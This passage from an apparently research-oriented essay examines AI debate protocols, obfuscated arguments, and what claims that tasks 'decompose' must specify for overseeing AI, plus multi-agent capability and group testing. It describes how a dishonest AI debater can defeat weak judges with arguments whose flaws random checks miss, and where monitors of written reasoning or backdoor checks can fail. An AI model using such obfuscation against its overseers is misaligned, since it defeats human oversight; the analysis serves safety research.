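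Each further round doubles the number of steps, and still only one of them is false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 steps, so a step picked at random is almost certainly true.

If the judge can check 100 of the pieces, the chance of finding the false one is about one in 10,500. A sound argument of the same length would pass every time. So a judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound should be 50.002% confident after 100 successful checks. Bob can't guide the judge either. In the dispute over a million puzzle moves, the honest debater knew the position halfway through and could always say which half contained the mistake. Here Bob has to guess the correct half 20 times in a row, and he succeeds about once in a million debates.

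Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some number X and none above it. An opponent who could reliably tell which claim was false could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a careful judge, who might realise that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so the opponent's failure to find one proves little. But they built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and these had no such giveaway.

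The honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them already had about 30 steps with less than half the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. A reader suggested a second debate about whether the dishonest argument was of the suspicious kind. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious thing to try, but an expert may be suspicious because, after solving many physics problems, they feel that this approach will get messy, and that is hard to prove to a layperson in small steps.

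The factored cognition hypothesis may therefore be true of a question and still not help the judge, because the wrong answer has a tree that looks the same as the right answer's tree of checkable steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it takes many flaws to ruin it. They expected amplification to have the same limitation. If the model can't answer some of the subquestions, people may not notice unless they unpack the whole tree.

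### Writing out every step

The bottleneck is the opponent's search for a mistake, not the judge's check of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that a judge has to read very little if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose one debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and her opponent, Bob, names one gate that she got wrong. With 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for its output and two inputs. These 23 bits are enough because Bob has already found the mistake.

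Real debaters have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives rules under which an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice must write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob predicts what a person would say about each step, and the judge rules on the one he disputes. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the argument's length.

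These rules prevent obfuscation because Alice can't stop at a step like "if B, then A" if nobody can judge it. But they require a complete argument that is short enough to write down and that people could check in full with enough patience. The protocol doesn't help an AI that reached its answer by a route with no such argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that case open.

When human judgements vary, they also assume that the final answer doesn't depend too much on small errors in estimating those judgements. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to exclude a study because of a clear flaw. Alice estimates that three-quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see it is close enough to her estimate. Small errors in such estimates are unavoidable, and a number K limits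 how far they can be magnified in the result. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K.

Averages are robust to small errors in the pieces, but some other results are not. If each of 100 yes-or-no answers has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the proportion of yeses will hardly change, but a check of whether the number of yeses is odd will give the wrong result about 43% of the time.

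### Putting probabilities on the parts

People most want help with large arguments, and writing these out in full gives up the main advantage of debate, which was that it visited only a small part of a huge tree. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep this advantage by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and her reward is larger the further off he was.

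Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice won under the old rules because Bob couldn't find the flaw, but the new rules require her to find a flaw in his estimates, and Bob wins if neither debater finds a flaw.

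Bob can now defeat good arguments with vague doubt. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, a 10% doubt about each may be enough to defeat it. An honest Alice is therefore sure to do well only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, whenever no subclaim's probability changes by more than ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. When two-thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. When a conclusion needs every one of *q* steps, ρ is *q*. Without stability, the protocol is still safe in the sense that false claims lose on average, but it also rejects true claims.

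This is a real advance on the obfuscated arguments problem, but it has weaknesses. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The proven limit on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99 studies. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, and it builds that strategy by a procedure nobody can run, because every step requires the true answers. As with the small circuits for the halting problem, the strategy still has to be found, and the hope is that training will find it.

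### Arguments that don't hang on one step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes several of these weaknesses. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim. He never has to know which subclaim is false. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim.

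Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because most of 99 papers support it, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding one of these by checking a paper at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, she loses the majority if just one of them doesn't, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. The table shows what happens if she supports every claim in the same way for three levels.

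| Alice's support at each level | Chance of a false pick, at worst | Chance over three levels | Debates needed to catch her 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers, majority decides | 26% | 1.7% | about 270 |
| 50 of 99 papers, majority decides | 2% | 0.0008% | about 580,000 |
| 99 steps that must all be true | 1% | 0.0001% | about 4.5 million |

The full tree has 970,299 endpoints, so the method saves a huge amount of work in the first case and none in the last. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question. The 2025 protocol guaranteed only that honest play would win on average, and Bob's strategy depended on Alice's.

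Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better under the same assumptions. If an argument has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, and its endpoints are all different, then Bob and the judge need human verdicts on roughly ρᵈ of them. The obfuscated argument with 20 levels has a ρ of 2, so to be right 99% of the time, they would have to check at least 1.03 million of its 1.05 million steps. Barnes and Christiano had suspected this from watching people argue about physics, and the theorem confirms it for any protocol that can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how people reach them.

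How much this limits debate depends on which claims people need to check. Many scientific conclusions rest on overlapping evidence. Mathematical proofs don't, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those in Lean instead. Claims about safety are often fragile. "This program has no backdoor" is false if a single line contains one, and "the agent did nothing harmful this week" is false if it did one harmful thing. An honest debater can sometimes make such a claim less fragile, for example by running many overlapping tests on the code so that the claim doesn't depend on any single test. Where nobody can do that, these protocols reject the claim even when it is true.

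They also treat a person's verdict on a single step as correct, apart from random variation. If people reliably misjudge some kind of step, an honest debater who points out the error will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve. In the search through a billion plans, the hundred harmful ones got full marks because of such errors, and a debate over any of them could end with the same verdict.

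## What must an argument about dangerous AI say about its decomposition?

Two people can say that the same task "decomposes", and one can be right while the other is wrong, because they have different limits in mind. Someone who supervises an AI system piece by piece has to be able to check the pieces, while someone who only wants the combined result needs it to work at a price they can pay.

### A claim that could be false

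Let *S* be the greatest size allowed, *D* the greatest depth, *c* the highest piece capability, *b* the most information that may pass into or out of one piece, and *a* the ability of the decomposer. Then:

*A task decomposes relative to (S, D, c, b, a) if a decomposer of ability a can find a split that performs the task and stays within S, D, c and b.*

If the workers make mistakes, the task must also include a required success rate. Long multiplication shows that 987 × 123 decomposes relative to a size of 14, a depth of 6, workers who know the times table and can add four small numbers, an interface of numbers below 100, and a decomposer who learned the method at school. It therefore decomposes relative to a size of 20, or to abler workers, because loosening a limit never rules out a split. The example doesn't show whether it decomposes relative to a size of 10.

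According to some threat models, a danger requires an AI that nobody can split into weaker ones. With the limits added, the claim is that no decomposer of ability *a* can produce a split of the dangerous task that stays within *S*, *D*, *c* and *b*. Without any limits, the claim is false for every task a computer can do. Omitting just one limit can also make it false, since one worker can do the whole task if *c* is unlimited, and the planner can if *a* is unlimited.

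### Which limits each argument needs

The table restates four arguments from earlier sections in this form. Two depend on a split existing, and the other two depend on no split existing.

| Argument | Claim | Size and depth | Piece capability | Interface | Decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judges can oversee a strong system | A split exists | What the judges can get through before they must decide | What a judge can reliably verify | What a judge can read and understand | The strong system in debate; the workers themselves in HCH |
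| The danger comes only from an undivided system | No split exists | The most that anyone who might cause the harm could afford | Well below the undivided system | Whatever the workers' channels can carry | The best planner available without the undivided system |
| Bounded services can replace a general agent | A split exists | Competitive with the general agent in cost and time | Any ability, for a narrow purpose | What each service needs for its purpose | People, or another service |
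| Monitors can catch harmful plans in written reasoning | No split exists | What fits inside the network between two readable tokens | One simple operation | The network's internal numbers | Training |

The limits in the third row come from Drexler. A judge in the first row could not use one of Drexler's services as a piece unless someone split its work further. The workers in the last row are as simple as the clerks who copied a language model's arithmetic. The important question for that row is whether a chain too short to pass through any text can produce a harmful plan.

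An overseer also has less room for failure than someone assembling a capability. Suppose a split works 5% of the time. Someone who can recognise a good result and make 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one. Now suppose an overseer's method catches 95% of harmful actions. Over 100 such actions, it has the same 99.4% chance of missing at least one. The assembler can also use pieces that nobody understands. So the same task can decompose for someone who wants the result but not for someone who has to supervise it.

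### A year of research in one-day pieces

Suppose a research programme would take one scientist a year (250 working days), and the available models are reliable for a day. Whether a team of these models could do it depends first on what "reliable for a day" means. METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves half the time. A model with a one-day horizon would complete 250 such tasks in a row less than once in 10⁷⁵ attempts.

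Task length in days is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest.

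The rest of the example uses made-up numbers. Suppose a worker who receives a five-page brief gets the day's work right 80% of the time. With only a paragraph, the rate is 20%, because the worker knows too little about what the others have found. With the whole record of the programme it is 60%, because models make more mistakes when they have a lot to read. If a human expert plans the programme, half of the pieces turn out to be worth doing. If one of the worker models plans it, one in twenty does. Each morning somebody can tell whether the previous day's work was correct and useful, and the programme is complete after 250 days' work that was both. The expected number of worker-days is then

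250 / (share done correctly × share worth doing).

| Planner | One paragraph each | Five pages each | The whole record each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 2,500 | 625 | 833 |
| One of the worker models | 25,000 | 6,250 | 8,333 |

With a budget of 1,000 worker-days, the programme decomposes in two of the six cases, both with the expert as planner. With 10,000, it decomposes in five. Two people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether the research "decomposes" if one assumes an expert planner and the other assumes a team of models working on its own.

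A deadline changes the result again. Suppose the expert is planning, the briefs are five pages long, and 100 of the 250 useful pieces must be done in sequence. Each attempt has a 40% chance of being both correct and useful, so the sequence takes 250 days if workers make one attempt at a time. If five workers attempt each piece in parallel, at least one succeeds 92% of the time and the sequence takes about 108 days. It then uses 542 worker-days instead of 250, which brings the whole programme to 917, still within the budget of 1,000. But this assumes that the five workers fail independently. If copies of one model all fail on the same pieces, adding more copies won't finish the sequence sooner.

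The programme in this example depends mostly on the morning check. If nobody could tell until the end of the year which days' work had been right and worth doing, the probability of 250 good days in a row would be below one in 10⁹⁹, even with the expert's plan and five-page briefs. The check is itself a piece, so the limit on piece capability applies to it too. If only a better researcher than any of the workers can see that a result is useful, the programme doesn't decompose among those workers.

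Current models seem to be weakest at choosing the pieces. METR's latest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities used in AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one of the tasks, which was to design new evaluations of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A team of these models could probably do many of the one-day pieces, but it would still need a person to choose them.

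A claim about AI research also needs a budget, because the amount spent can determine whether an agent or a person achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend roughly $2,500 in that contest for each 1% gain in speed, and two leading contributors said that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models may do better, and the agents worked alone, so the figures don't measure what a well-planned team could do.

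### How much to tell each worker

The middle column of the example's table does best because the five-page brief is a compromise between too little information and too much. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this compromise. An agent that does the whole task alone makes more errors as the text it must keep in view grows. A fresh agent avoids this, but some information is lost each time one agent summarises its work for the next.

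In one illustration, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its error rate starts at about 1% and reaches 19% by the hundredth transaction. At those rates, a single agent gets through 100 transactions without a mistake about once in 49,000 attempts. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, and each handover adds about a 2% chance of failure, the team succeeds 5% of the time. If a new agent takes over after every five transactions, the team succeeds 16% of the time.

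Anchan and Sen then measured the two kinds of loss for one language model on a real ledger task, and predicted from them that a team of five-step agents would overtake a single agent at about 10 steps. The team won at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested no shorter lengths, so they did not confirm the crossing point itself. The result covers only one task and one model, but few claims about decomposition come with a measured interface loss, and this one produced a testable prediction.

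### Successes, failures and proofs

A single working decomposition proves that one exists under its own limits and any looser ones. *SCOPE* (2026), for example, turns written policies into programs of simple checks that a language model carries out. Two inexpensive models following these programs were about as accurate as two leading reasoning models given the whole task. The result shows that those tasks can be split among workers of that ability, but it doesn't extend to other tasks.

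An argument about dangerous AI must also state the limits of any success it cites. For example, the million-move run by Meyerson and colleagues is evidence only about a decomposer who already knows the solution.

Failed searches are much weaker evidence. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that automatically design a team of agents for a task. Asking one model the same question five times and taking the majority answer usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. They then built a task that ought to suit a team: searching tables of share prices to work out when each of several investors could reach a target profit. The automatic designs again did worse. But the researchers had also split the task by hand, using one agent to interpret the question, others to look up figures and calculate, and ordinary code to coordinate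 them. Anchan and Sen report that this split raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%.

The task can be decomposed, but the six automatic systems were poor at decomposing it, and anyone who had seen only their results might have concluded that it couldn't be done. The researchers found a split that worked, but they had designed the task, so their success doesn't show that experts can usually find one. The same split didn't help the older GPT-4o, because that model couldn't do the pieces well enough.

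A failure to find a usable split is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was better. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a usable split exists, and thinks a team of researchers would have a 10% chance of finding it if it does. One team's failure lowers the probability that a split exists from 50% to 47%, and six independent failures lower it to 35%. If each team had a 50% chance of finding an existing split, six independent failures would lower it to under 2%. So the failure of a long, well-funded search by people who have solved similar problems can be strong evidence. Failures by six systems that share the same methods are much weaker evidence than six independent failures.

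People state a failure to find a useful decomposition as a fact about the task. Gowda writes that naming an unlabelled part of a three-dimensional scene "does not decompose" and calls it part of an "irreducible core". Gowda showed that one ordinary program couldn't do this, but someone may still write another that splits the task usefully.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, are more careful about limits. They compared a single agent with four standard team designs in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. The best team result was an 80.8% improvement over the single agent, on financial analysis. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. The planning result covers only four designs at one budget, and a better split or a larger budget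 might reverse it, so it doesn't show that planning can't be decomposed.

Proofs that no split exists would be conclusive, but they are rare and mostly concern circuits, such as those for the permanent. Theorems about teams of language models seem to contradict one another. Some show that a single agent does at least as well as any team with the same information and computation. Others show that a team's advantage grows without limit as the task gets longer. Anchan and Sen trace much of the conflict to what each side holds fixed. The theorems that favour a single agent assume that it uses a long text as well as a short one, while one prominent theorem that favours teams lets the team make many more calls than the single agent. Even if their assumptions hold, the single-agent theorems show only that splitting brings no advantage, not that a team can't do the task.

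The two arguments in the table that depend on there being no split are therefore harder to support, and they are also the reassuring ones. If only an undivided system is dangerous, people can concentrate on such systems, and if harmful plans can't form without written reasoning, monitors can look for them there. Supporters of either view rarely have a proof, so they have to show that somebody has searched hard for a split and would probably have found one if it existed. Even a good search can fail for a long time, as it did for more than 25 years before the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell.

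### General capability from a network of weaker agents

The "patchwork" hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of less capable agents. For that to happen, almost every task people do would have to be divisible into pieces, none of which needs a general system, at a price someone would pay.

Tomašev and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Specialised agents are often cheaper than one leading model, and shared communication standards make it easier to find agents and pass work between them. They expect the network to stay sparse as long as connecting agents is expensive. Its abilities might then grow gradually, or jump when somebody introduces better software for dividing tasks. They even consider it possible without a central coordinator, if agents borrow or buy skills from one another.

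So far, large numbers of agents haven't been enough. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents that looked like ordinary members to post tasks on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. Some tasks needed difficult reasoning, some required combining facts from several comments, and some were as simple as counting in turn. The network did worse than individual leading models on the difficult problems and often failed at counting, mainly because most posts received no reply. When agents did respond, they could often combine the facts correctly.

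This is good evidence that putting many agents in one place isn't enough to produce general capability. But MoltBook had no planner, and its agents didn't have to answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about a network that has a planner and pays its agents to work.

Supporters of the network approach often assume a planner. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes a "Principal Investigator" agent, which might be a large general-purpose model, that breaks up a goal, assigns the parts to specialists and combines their results. Such a team may well achieve more than its leader could alone. But if it works only with a leader far more capable than the rest, the capability doesn't come from weak agents, and testing the leader would reveal much of the danger. The patchwork hypothesis is more worrying if an ordinary member, or simple software, can do the planning. *Position*, which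 also favours teams of agents, acknowledges that nobody has proved theoretically that they are better overall than a single model.

A capable leader might at least reduce the need for middle management. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would remove several layers of summaries. The leader would still have to use what a million employees told it, and Anchan and Sen's model implies that this gets harder as the amount of text grows.

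Two later works draw consequences for testing. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that an operator could change a group's collective ability by improving only the routing and communication between agents. Evaluations of each agent would detect nothing, since no agent would have changed. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes rules for economies of AI agents. It acknowledges that its safeguards assume general intelligence will appear in one identifiable agent, and sets out to extend its monitoring to groups.

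When a developer tests one model and finds that it can't do a dangerous task, the result applies to a size of about 1 and doesn't show what twenty copies could do with a good plan. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* shows that people can misuse models together even when each is safe individually. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that a group routinely completes but no member can complete alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

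No developer can test every group of models. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion teams of ten, and each team could divide a task in many ways. A developer can instead report the limits of its tests, for example that no team of up to twenty copies of its model completed the task on a $10,000 budget when the best available model planned the work. Even if the tested model never changes, this result goes out of date as cheaper models allow larger teams and better planners become available.

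Testing groups of AI systems still wouldn't show how dangerous they are. *AGIs as collectives* argues that whether a group is more dangerous than an equally intelligent single system depends mainly on how its members were trained. On that view, a developer who learns that a capability decomposes knows more about where it could appear, but still doesn't know whether a group with it would be safer than a single system.

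### "At reasonable cost"

Defenders of these arguments can reply that "this task decomposes" has always meant that it decomposes with a reasonable amount of work, just as an engineer who says a bridge can be built means for a sum somebody might spend. On this reading, a critic who points out that a building full of clerks could do the task has not refuted their claim.

That is fair for some people in this debate. Christiano regarded a scheme ten times slower than its competitors as almost hopeless, so he plainly cared about efficiency. Drexler's claim that a general agent would add little value makes sense only if services can compete with it on price. Meyerson and colleagues mention the decomposition into processor operations to set it aside.

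The reply does not fit other statements well. The informal version of the factored cognition hypothesis does not mention the amount of work required. Ought describes an ever-growing tree of 15-minute workers and asks which tasks "would stay out of reach, if any". In the online discussion of debate, the participant who defended checkable trees thought the claim was presumably false if the depth of the tree had a fixed limit, so adding "at reasonable cost" would turn it into a claim that participant rejected.

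Ought and the others had a reason to ignore how much computation a decomposition takes, since they wanted to know what an ideal tree of subtasks could do before anyone tried to compress it by training. But the amount of computation still matters when we ask what training can compress.

Even where people did mean "at reasonable cost", the phrase covers only some of the limits. It restricts size, depth if waiting counts as a cost, and the decomposer if the cost includes finding the split. It doesn't restrict how much capability a piece can require, since the arrangement that costs least may be to hire one very able worker. It also doesn't require the pieces to be readable, so a split could have a reasonable cost and still be useless to an overseer.

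How much work is acceptable also depends on who is funding it. In the research example, the team that planned its own work needed 6,250 worker-days with five-page briefs. A government might think that reasonable for a programme it badly wanted, while a small company would have given up at 1,000.
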